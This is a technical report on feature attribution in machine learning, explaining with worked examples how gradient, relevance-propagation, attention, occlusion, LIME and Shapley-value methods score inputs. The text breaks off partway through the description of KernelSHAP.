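# Feature attribution: finding which inputs and internal features drive a neural network's output

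## What does it mean to say that a feature drove a model's output?

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. Each method gives every part of the model's input a number that represents its share in the output. The parts are pixels in a photograph, words in a text, and columns such as age or blood pressure in a hospital record. Developers use the numbers to look for faults and hidden biases in a model, and scientists use them to look for patterns a model has learned from their data.

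The field grew out of several older lines of work. In computer vision, Simonyan and colleagues proposed in 2013 to shade each pixel of an image by how strongly the model's output responds to it, producing a "saliency map". In game theory, Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Statisticians had long wanted to know how much each variable adds to a regression, and by 2001 they were applying Shapley's rule to linear models.

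There are now dozens of attribution methods, and they often disagree. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) show in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* that nine popular methods highlight quite different pixels in the same photograph of a bird. The methods disagree partly because they measure different things under one name. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue in *Null importance* that there is no single answer to which features matter, and that researchers should not benchmark two methods against each other unless both target the same kind of relevance.

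### The model as a function

For attribution purposes, a trained model is a function, f, that takes in features and returns an output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers usually train one. They collect pairs of inputs and known answers, called training data, and adjust the function's internal parameters until its outputs are close to the answers. The paper's example is a network that uses the age and existing illnesses of critical care patients to predict which of them will die. Attribution begins after training, when f no longer changes.

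From here on, a feature is any unit that can receive a score, called its attribution score. A predictor is a feature the model uses to produce its output, whether or not that feature causes the outcome in the world.

Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so their features are usually tokens. A network with several possible answers computes a raw number, called a logit, for each one, then converts the logits into probabilities. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the logit of one chosen answer as the output f(x). Each set of scores therefore applies to one answer. The pixels that raise the logit for "bird" may not be the ones that lower the logit for "aeroplane". The network also computes many intermediate numbers between input and output, called activations, and these can serve as features too. The gradient is the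 rate at which the output changes as each feature changes by a very small amount.

### Sensitivity, contribution, reliance and cause

Someone who says that a feature mattered may mean that the output is sensitive to it, that it contributed a lot to this particular output, that the model relies on it across a whole dataset, or that it causes the outcome in the world. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, even in very small examples.

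Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish sensitivity from contribution using the example of an investor whose capital after ten years is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. An extra dollar returns $1.05 in the first investment and $10 in the second, so C is far more sensitive to x₂. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributed $105,000 of the final $115,000. Sensitivities are useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, while contributions explain where the present balance came from.

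*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is in units of output. The same paper uses the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂), which gives a starker reversal at the point (0, 0). The slope is 1 in x₁ and 0 in x₂, yet the sine term adds nothing to the output and the cosine term supplies all of it. Those contributions are measured relative to an output of zero. If they are measured relative to the output at (0, 0) instead, neither feature contributed anything, because the two inputs being compared are the same.

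So a contribution is always relative to a baseline, which is the input, or distribution of inputs, that stands for a feature's absence. In the investment example, the baseline was no money in either account. One set of scores also can't serve both purposes in general. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves this with a counting argument: a linear model with D features has D slopes and a constant, one more number than D scores can represent.

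Saying that a model relies on a feature describes its behavior across many inputs. Papers call scores for one output "local" and scores for a whole dataset "global". *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) also distinguishes features that move the model's predictions from features that make those predictions more accurate. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where features do the first but not the second. A model made of decision trees was trained on a small sample of 20 features and a target, all generated at random, and it fitted the noise. A method based on Shapley's rule gave clearly non-zero scores to the features that the trees had used. Shuffling any one feature's values in fresh test data did not reduce accuracy, because the model had no predictive accuracy on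 that data to begin with. Both results are correct, because the model relied on features that carried no information about the target.

Saying that a feature causes an outcome in the world is a different kind of claim, because f holds only associations. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of a model that forecasts tomorrow's weather from the feature "wet ground". The feature is useful because it indicates today's weather, but hosing down the street will not bring rain. Molnar and colleagues show that the size of a weight is little help in identifying causes. They simulated data with five features, three of which did not cause the outcome, and fitted a linear model that explained 94% of the variance. All five weights were between 0.32 and 0.35 in absolute value.

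A feature can get a high score without having any statistical link to the outcome. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a measurement x₁ equals the true quantity y minus an unrelated disturbance, and x₂ records the disturbance. The best model is f = x₁ + x₂. If y is 5 and the disturbance is 2, then x₁ is 3 and the model returns 5. If x₂ is set to 0, the model returns 3, so x₂ seems to have contributed 2, although knowing x₂ alone would not help anyone guess y. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Age can be a suppressor in medicine. If a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, a model may still need age to work out what blood pressure is normal for the patient. Haufe and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the phrase "using a feature". This report calls x₂ a predictor, but that word does not imply a statistical link to the outcome.

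Attribution can also miss a real cause. Raskutti and colleagues consider a chain in which X causes M and M causes Y. A model that is given M can ignore X without losing accuracy, so X may get a score of zero even though it causes Y.

In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) identify conditions under which a change in a prediction reveals a direct cause. Without such conditions, they regard the change as an association. In practice, people treat associations as causes without noticing. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) documents this in business research, where statements about what a model predicts turn into statements about what happens. For example, "the model predicts higher sales for stores with more staff" is a finding about f, and showing that more staff raise sales would require other evidence.

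### Removing one feature at a time

The most direct way to measure a contribution is to take the feature away and run the model again, which researchers call ablation. Most models cannot accept an input with a hole in it, so in practice the analyst replaces the feature with its baseline value. For an input x and a baseline b, the leave-one-out score of feature i is

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ).

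A positive score means that the feature raised the output, and a negative score means that it lowered it. Covert and colleagues trace the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one respect. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied the method to language by erasing words, single dimensions of word vectors and hidden units inside the network. It also used negative scores to identify what the model had wrongly focused on, since erasing those pieces improved its decision. The leave-one-out score defined here keeps the model unchanged, whereas some statisticians train a new model without the feature, which shows whether the other features could make up for its loss.

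Leave-one-out scores can be zero for features that together determine the output. For example, a filter might flag film reviews as negative when they contain "dreadful" or "tedious". Its output is f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), where x₁ is 1 if the review contains "dreadful" and 0 if not, and x₂ is defined the same way for "tedious". A review with both words has input (1, 1) and output 1. Removing either word leaves the output at min(1 + 0, 1) = 1, so each word has a leave-one-out score of zero. Removing both gives the baseline input (0, 0) and an output of 0, so together the two words account for the whole output.

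Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a small network with this behaviour to show that gradients also miss the features' contributions. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a small change to either feature does not change the output. They call this effect saturation.

An analyst could also start from the baseline, an empty review, and add each clue on its own. Either clue alone takes the output from 0 to 1, so each now scores 1, and the total is twice the actual change in output. Shapley's rule averages each clue's contribution over the orders in which the clues could be added, which gives each clue one half.

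| Score at (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | Clue 1 | Clue 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each clue added alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Only the last row adds up to the output minus the baseline output, a property called completeness. But completeness doesn't determine how to divide the credit, since giving all of it to clue 1 and none to clue 2 would also satisfy it. In the terms of *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024), the leave-one-out score relates to whether a feature is necessary for the output, and the score from adding it alone relates to whether it is sufficient. Here each clue is sufficient but neither is necessary, so there is no single obvious answer to which clue mattered. Real text and images are full of this kind of redundancy.

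### Where the training data comes in

The scores in the table depend on the choice of baseline, which here is (0, 0). Sarpong and Commey list the usual options: all zeros, the average input, a neutral stand-in such as a blurred image, or samples from the training distribution. Many methods based on Shapley's rule use the last option. As *VARSHAP* (2025) explains, they imitate a feature's absence by drawing replacement values for it from the whole dataset, so the score for one patient or review depends on the data for all the others.

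Analysts also use the training set as the collection over which they add up scores to measure reliance, although many prefer held-out examples for the reason Molnar and colleagues showed with random data. The sum depends on the collection as well as the model. Suppose the same filter is applied to two sets of reviews. In the first set, "dreadful" and "tedious" always appear together, so every leave-one-out score is zero, and so is every sum. In the second, no review contains more than one of them, and each word scores 1 wherever it appears.

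Shortcuts come from the training set. A shortcut, also called a spurious signal, is a predictor that works in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Haufe and colleagues cite Lapuschkin and colleagues, who used attribution to help uncover a watermark that happened to appear with the right answer in a set of training images. A model that relies on the watermark will do well until it is given images without one. The choice of baseline can hide this fault. If the analyst draws replacement pixels only from images of the same class, one watermark will often replace another, and the shortcut's score will shrink.

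### With and without access to the model's internals

To compute leave-one-out scores, an analyst only needs to submit inputs and read outputs. Such methods work on any model, so Molnar and colleagues call them model-agnostic, and they are the only kind an outsider can use on a company's model over the internet. They can be slow because every removal requires another run of the model. Ancona and colleagues mention waits of up to hours for a single image.

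Gradient methods need the network's weights and activations because they work backwards through its calculations from the output to the input. Any method that scores features inside the network needs them too. A backward pass scores all the input features at once, however many there are, but its scores are harder to check than leave-one-out scores. A leave-one-out score is a change in the output that anyone can reproduce by running the model twice. Ancona and colleagues concede that scores from a backward pass can hardly be tied to any particular change in the output.

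## How do gradients and backward passes trace an output to its inputs?

A neural network computes its output from its input in a long series of simple steps, such as multiplying by weights, adding, and applying ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A forward pass runs these steps in order. A backward pass goes through them in reverse and combines their slopes using the chain rule to get the output's gradient with respect to each input feature. Training uses the same procedure, so every deep learning library includes it.

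### Gradient and gradient times input

The plain gradient takes the slope itself as the score:

Gᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ.

Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. In a language model, each token enters the network as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the gradient has one slope for each number. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, add up the absolute values or the squares of these slopes to get one score per token. This score is never negative, so it can't show whether the token raised or lowered the output.

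A slope is also a sensitivity and not a contribution, as the investor's example showed. Multiplying it by the feature's value gives a contribution:

GIᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ.

This method takes the same amount of compute. For the investor, the scores are exactly the two contributions. In any linear model without a constant term, the scores equal the leave-one-out scores with a baseline of zero. To score a token, the analyst multiplies each number in its embedding by that number's slope and adds the products, which keeps the sign.

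Deep networks are not linear, so both scores can miss a feature completely. The film-review filter, f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), is flat at (1, 1), so the gradient is 0 for both clues, and multiplying it by the input value of 1 still gives 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show that this can happen even with a single feature. Their function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though only x could have raised the output. They propose, as a minimum requirement, that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score.

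### SmoothGrad and integrated gradients

Gradients are also noisy. In a deep network the slope can change sharply between two inputs that look the same to a person, and the resulting heatmaps are speckled. Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad in 2017 to reduce the noise. It averages the gradient over n copies of the input, each with different random noise uₖ added:

SGᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ ∂f(x + uₖ)/∂xᵢ.

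SmoothGrad needs a separate forward and backward pass for each noisy copy of the input. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) compared it with the plain gradient on the image classifier VGG16 and found that SmoothGrad took about 18 times as long, but its pixel scores were better. The test blurs the highest-scoring pixels first, then starts again with the lowest-scoring ones, and measures the area between the two output curves. A large area means that the scores separate the pixels that matter from those that don't. The area was 1.50 for SmoothGrad and 0.73 for the plain gradient.

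This advantage doesn't carry over to transformers, the architecture behind most language models and many image models. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) used a similar measure on an image transformer, where SmoothGrad scored −0.04, compared with 0.80 for gradient times input and 0.01 for random scores. SmoothGrad did worse than random when Llama 2 was predicting the next word of Wikipedia text.

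SmoothGrad barely helps with flat regions either. In the review filter, a noisy copy has a non-zero slope only if the noise pushes x₁ + x₂ from 2 to below 1. With noise of standard deviation 0.2 on each clue, this happens in about 2 of every 10,000 copies, so each clue scores about 0.0002.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, avoids the problem by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline b to the input x, along a straight line:

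IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα.

For the review filter with baseline (0, 0), both features equal α a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input, and the output is min(2α, 1). The slope with respect to each feature is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the change in the feature, 1 − 0, gives each feature a score of 0.5. The two scores sum to 1, the total change in output, so they satisfy completeness. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness for any network whose output changes without jumps, because adding up the slopes along a path recovers the total change.

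In practice the analyst replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. The correct total is known from completeness, so the analyst can add points if the scores don't sum to it.

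The result matches the Shapley values for the filter, but the two methods can differ. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with both baselines at zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is smaller at every point on the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley's rule gives each feature one half because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. The baseline is typically a black image or embeddings of zeros.

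On language models, integrated gradients scores much higher than gradient times input and the plain gradient, which take less compute. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tested all three on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how much of the correct answer's probability remained when they kept only the top-scoring tokens, and subtracted how much remained when they removed those tokens. On questions about a passage of text, integrated gradients scored 61.6, gradient times input 29.2 and the plain gradient −3.3, compared with 1.8 for random scores. On film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, integrated gradients scored only 11.1, and the other two were near the random score of 1.5.

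### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, needs only one backward pass. It treats the output f(x) as a quantity of "relevance" and redistributes it from each layer to the one before, using rules that keep the total the same. This property, called conservation, amounts to completeness at every layer, with zero as the baseline output.

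The basic rule applies to a neuron j that computes a weighted sum zⱼ of its inputs xᵢ, with weights wᵢⱼ. Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it supplied:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] · Rⱼ.

The small number ε prevents division by zero and gives the epsilon rule its name. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with value 4 and relevance 8, they receive relevances of 6 and 2. Relevance passes through a function like ReLU unchanged, since ReLU has one input and one output.

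Most neurons also add a constant, called a bias, which receives a share of the relevance. Arras and colleagues point out that the input scores therefore sum exactly to the output only when all biases are zero. For example, a network could compute the review filter as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1) the ReLU returns 0, so the constant 1 supplies the whole output and receives all the relevance, and both clues score 0 again. The epsilon rule is closer to gradient times input than it looks, and Deng and colleagues put both in a single family of modified gradients.

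LRP's strength is that each kind of layer can have its own rule. The gamma rule, for instance, gives extra weight to positive contributions, which suppresses noise in image models. In the image-transformer test by Achtibat and colleagues, replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule raised the score of one version of LRP from 2.53 to 6.06, while integrated gradients scored 1.54.

### Two ways through an attention layer

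Transformers need their own rules because of attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. For each token, the network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, and the softmax function turns the results into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The token then receives the weighted average of the values. The layer therefore multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input.

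Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) worked out in *XAI for Transformers* how this affects gradient times input. In a product y = a·b, the slope in a is b, so a scores ab. The other input, b, also scores ab, so the total is twice the output. Attention produces a similar surplus. LayerNorm, which rescales activations to a standard spread, has the opposite effect. Multiplying all its inputs by the same factor hardly changes its output, so their scores sum to nearly zero. In one transformer that classified handwritten digits, the sum of the scores tended to fall as the output rose.

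Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights, and the number LayerNorm divides by, as constants during the backward pass. Relevance then flows back through the values but not through the queries or keys. Later papers call this CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation". Implementing it takes a few changed lines of code, followed by ordinary gradient times input. Ali and colleagues tested it by revealing the words of a film-review sentence in order of score and tracking the probability of the correct class. The area under the probability curve rose from 0.847 for gradient times input to 0.908. The LayerNorm change alone reached 0.907, so freezing the attention weights added very little on this dataset.

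Achtibat and colleagues object that a method which ignores the attention weights leaves out how the model selected the tokens it used. Their version, AttnLRP, splits the relevance of each product equally, half to the attention weight and half to the value. The weight's half continues back through softmax to the queries and keys, by the rule

Rᵢ = zᵢ · (R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ),

where zᵢ is an input to softmax, sᵢ the corresponding output, and R′ the relevance arriving from above. This step does not conserve relevance. Given n zeros, softmax still returns 1/n for each, and the rule treats this built-in output as a bias that absorbs a share.

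For Llama 2 on film reviews, the area between the removal curves was 2.50 for AttnLRP, 1.72 for CP-LRP and 1.23 for integrated gradients. On next-word prediction, the areas were 10.93, 7.85 and 4.05, respectively. AttnLRP takes about as much compute as a single backward pass.

### Scores that depend on the order of multiplication

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an attribution method should give the same scores for two networks that compute the same function, even if they compute it by different steps. They call this property implementation invariance. Gradients have it because the chain rule gives the same overall slope however the calculation is divided, and integrated gradients inherits it. LRP replaces slopes with ratios, and the result can depend on how the calculation is divided. The 2017 paper by Sundararajan and colleagues includes two equivalent ReLU networks for which LRP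 gives different scores.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) reports the same fault in AttnLRP's rule for products. Its example multiplies the inputs 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the backward pass splits 24 equally between the product (2 × 3) and the 4, then splits the product's 12 equally between the 2 and the 3, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If the network computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12 and the other two inputs get 6 each. Leave-one-out gives every input 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the output zero.

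A complete method's scores must sum to the output, which is 24, so no complete method could reproduce those leave-one-out scores, which sum to 72. AttnLRP's error is in the ranking, because it gives the 4 either twice or half the score of the 2, depending on where the brackets are. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros gives each input 8. Splitting the output equally among all three factors in one step would give the same scores, so the error comes from handling the factors two at a time.

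To test whether this matters beyond arithmetic, You et al. built two small digit classifiers with a simplified attention layer that has no softmax and multiplies queries, keys and values directly. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the layer's output. The two networks had the same weights and differed only in that order, yet the correlation between their AttnLRP scores was 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but these agreed poorly with the leave-one-out scores, with a correlation of −0.37, while AttnLRP's correlation was close to zero.

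In an ordinary transformer, the softmax between the two multiplications prevents swapping them, so the experiment doesn't carry over directly. A deployed model also has a fixed order of operations, so its scores will be the same every time. But part of each score may reflect how an engineer arranged the calculation.

### Which version tracks leave-one-out?

You et al. also compared the two treatments of attention in BERT, an older Google language model, after training it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used single sentences (the SST dataset) and full reviews (IMDB). For each text, they masked one token at a time to get leave-one-out scores, then correlated these with each method's scores. They also ran a removal test, in which a larger number means the method better separates relevant from irrelevant tokens.

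| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal test, SST | Removal test, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP correlates with leave-one-out much better on single sentences, but practically no better on full reviews. Even a correlation of 0.52 is modest, accounting for about a quarter of the variance.

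You and colleagues attribute much of the gap to AttnLRP's softmax rule. The rule uses slopes at the current input, which are of little help in predicting the effect of removing a token where attention is nearly flat. Their layer-by-layer results fit this explanation. Freezing the attention weights in only the last six of BERT's twelve layers gave a correlation of 0.55 on SST, slightly above full CP-LRP. Keeping AttnLRP's treatment in just the first two layers gave a correlation of 0.53 and a removal score of 0.95, better than full AttnLRP or full CP-LRP on both measures. On IMDB the same mixture made almost no difference.

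The removal tests don't produce a consistent winner. AttnLRP is clearly ahead on Llama 2, including on IMDB reviews, but on BERT it leads only for SST, and narrowly. Leave-one-out does worse than both LRP versions on these tests. The two-clue filter suggests this is because words that repeat the same sentiment each get a low leave-one-out score, which a test that removes many words together penalises. On IMDB, the removal test took out blocks of 16 tokens, so the comparison with single-token scores is rougher. The evidence favours CP-LRP for predicting the effect of deleting one word from a short text, and AttnLRP for ranking the tokens that jointly support a larger language model's output, though the evidence for AttnLRP comes mostly from tests by its own developers.

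### Attention weights as an explanation

Attention weights show how much each token draws on every other, and the forward pass already computes them, but they are incomplete as attribution scores. A token with a large weight may have a value vector that hardly affects the output. The weights also omit the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and, according to research that Achtibat and colleagues cite, store much of a model's factual knowledge. The weights are the same whichever answer the analyst asks about, and they are never negative, so they can't show that a word counted against the answer.

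Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace information back to the input. It has the same gaps, and in the BERT experiments its scores had almost no correlation with leave-one-out scores.

Attention weights can still identify the important inputs well when the answer is in one place. In tests by Jantsch and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, averaging the attention weights from the last token scored 72.4 on questions about a passage, while integrated gradients scored 61.6. On film reviews, the two methods scored almost the same, 11.5 and 11.1.

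### Positions, new architectures and the cost of many components

Several recent methods repair particular faults in this family. One concerns word order. A transformer has no built-in sense of it, so developers add information about each token's position, either to the embeddings or inside the attention layers. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier versions of LRP discard the relevance that belongs to this information, which breaks conservation. Their method treats every input as a pair, a token and its position, and gives relevance to both. Where the network adds a position vector P to an embedding E to form z, the position's share is

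R(P) = P · R(z) / (P + E + ε).

Many current models, including Llama and Qwen, instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. For these models, the method assigns relevance to the rotation in every layer. This requires a version of LRP that passes relevance back to the queries and keys, such as AttnLRP but not CP-LRP. Bakish and colleagues report more faithful scores than AttnLRP's on text and images. However, their last step adds up only the positive parts of the relevance, so the final scores no longer sum to the output.

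LRP also takes a lot of work to maintain, because each new architecture has needed new rules and often a modified copy of the model. DynamicLRP, proposed by Lee and Millan Arias, instead defines rules for 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, that make up nearly all networks. Deep learning libraries save only the values they need to compute gradients. The slope of an addition is always 1, so the library doesn't keep the numbers it added, but LRP needs them to split the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the split until it has recovered the numbers from earlier steps. Its rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for text, images and audio, and it matched AttnLRP on an image transformer. It still has the brackets problem, because multiplying in a different order gives a different sequence of operations.

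Layer-wise Target Propagation, from Jantsch and colleagues, scores many parts of a network using one forward and one backward pass, whereas the direct approach changes one part at a time and reruns the model. It starts from the direction in the final layer that raises the chosen token's logit and carries that direction backwards through the network. Each input token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the direction that reaches it, and the same calculation works for internal components. On the passage questions, this took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 seconds for the direct approach.

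The method is also relevant to the disagreement between AttnLRP and CP-LRP, because it has a setting that divides credit between the content a layer carries, such as the values, and the parts that control its flow, such as queries and keys. Token scores were best with 50% to 70% of the credit on content, which is closer to AttnLRP's equal split than to CP-LRP's all-or-nothing choice. At 50%, the method scored 74.8 on the passage questions and 30.2 on film reviews, where no other method in the comparison passed 12. The comparison did not include AttnLRP or CP-LRP, so it doesn't show whether the new method improves on them. The new method also uses AttnLRP's softmax rule, and its scores do not sum exactly to the logit.

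## How can predictors be found in a model that can only be queried?

Query-based methods find predictors by altering the input, running the model again, and measuring how the output changes. Unlike a backward pass, they don't need a network's weights. They also work on random forests and other collections of decision trees, where a backward pass fails because the output changes in steps and its slope is zero almost everywhere. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and how they turn the results into one score per feature.

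### Covering part of an image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an image classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across each photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position, a method now known as occlusion. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, one of the network's later layers responded most strongly to the lettering, but the classifier's answer was most sensitive to the wheel.

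An occlusion score is a leave-one-out score for a patch of pixels, and it takes one run of the model per position. The analyst must choose the patch size. A small patch may leave so much of the dog in view that the output hardly changes, while a large one can't show which part of the dog mattered. As with all leave-one-out scores, two patches that carry the same evidence can both score zero.

To get around this, an analyst has to remove features in combinations. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present and the rest take their baseline values. Deng and colleagues write the whole family of removal methods as one formula,

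aᵢ = Σ_S w_S · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

in which each method has its own weights w_S. Occlusion puts all the weight on a single set, the one that contains every feature except i.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a surrogate model that imitates the original near one input. LIME first describes the input as a list of parts that a person can understand, each marked present (1) or absent (0). The parts are words in a text, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels in an image, where absent patches are greyed out. The method then has four steps.

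1. Switch off random selections of parts to make several thousand altered inputs, and run the model on each.
2. Weight each altered input z by its closeness to the original x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
3. Choose a small number K of parts, then fit a linear model g to the outputs by minimising Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))². The limit on K keeps the surrogate sparse, so that a person can read it.
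4. Read the weights of g as attribution scores.

Using 5,000 altered inputs, LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees. It took about 10 minutes to explain each prediction from Google's Inception image network. Ribeiro and colleagues also used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out messages. For one message, the top-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group, so the classifier could use it as a shortcut.

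A LIME score depends heavily on σ, and the model does not determine which σ is right. For the film-review filter f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), the two-clue review has four versions: both words, either word alone, and neither. If their weights are 1, ¼, ¼ and 1/16, the best-fitting linear model gives each clue a score of 0.2. If all four count equally, each clue scores 0.5. If σ is very small, the scores approach the leave-one-out value of zero.

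LIME has other limits. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro" is responding to a property of the whole image, which no selection of patches can express. A model may also be too nonlinear near the input for any linear surrogate to fit. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate matches the model's outputs on the sampled inputs and showing the user this measurement with the scores.

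### The Shapley value

Shapley's rule uses every possible set of other features. For n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factorials have a simple meaning. If the features arrive one at a time in random order, the weight of S is the probability that exactly the features in S arrive before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output when feature i arrives.

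In the review filter, each clue adds 1 if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives second, which averages to 0.5.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency is the game theorists' name for completeness. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features if adding either one to any set of other features has the same effect. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for a feature that never changes the output. Linearity requires that when two models are added together, their scores add too.

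Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized the rule in machine learning under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They derived it from a slightly different set of conditions, including consistency. This condition requires that a feature's score not go down when the model changes so that the feature contributes the same or more, whichever other features are present.

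Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show that common scores for decision trees violate consistency. Their first tree gives a disease risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else, with an average of 20. An older method, Saabas, credits each symptom with the change in average risk after the tree tests for it. For a patient with both symptoms, fever is tested first and gets 20, then cough gets 40. The second tree adds 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough and tests for cough first. Cough matters more in this tree, but its Saabas score falls from 40 to 25, while fever's rises to 40. The Shapley values are 30 each for the first tree, and 35 for cough and 30 for fever for the second. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 online workers to divide the 60-point rise in the first tree, an equal split was the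 most common answer.

The axioms guarantee less about the model than they seem to. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that the axioms apply to v, which the analyst builds by deciding what "absent" means. When features are correlated, some definitions of "absent" give credit to a feature that f never uses.

Exact computation also quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Each feature is either present or absent, so the formula needs v for all 2ⁿ sets of n features. Two features need 4 runs of the model, and 20 need about a million, which takes 17 minutes at a millisecond per run. Fifty features would take more than 35,000 years. If the analyst also averages each v(S) over 50 rows of background data, these run counts and times are 50 times larger.

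### Sampling orderings

The simplest approximation samples orderings at random. For each one, the analyst starts from the baseline, switches the features to their real values one at a time in that order, and records each change in output. One ordering takes n + 1 runs and gives one measurement for every feature. The changes add up to f(x) minus the baseline output, so the estimates satisfy completeness however few orderings the analyst uses.

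The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orderings. In the review filter, a single ordering gives a clue either 1 or 0, and the average over 100 random orderings typically differs from the correct value of 0.5 by about 0.05. Reducing that error to 0.025 takes 400 orderings. An easy improvement is to follow each ordering with its reverse, and for the filter one such pair gives exactly 0.5.

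The analyst can instead sample each feature separately. This takes about twice as many runs per measurement, but the analyst can stop early on features whose contributions barely vary and use those runs for the others. Chen and colleagues found this worthwhile when there are many features. On a dataset with 280 features, the feature-by-feature methods converged fastest, probably because many features had little or no effect.

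### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's own approximation, KernelSHAP, keeps LIME's regression but changes the weights. They proved that a linear fit over all the altered inputs returns the exact Shapley values if an input with s of its n features present has the weight

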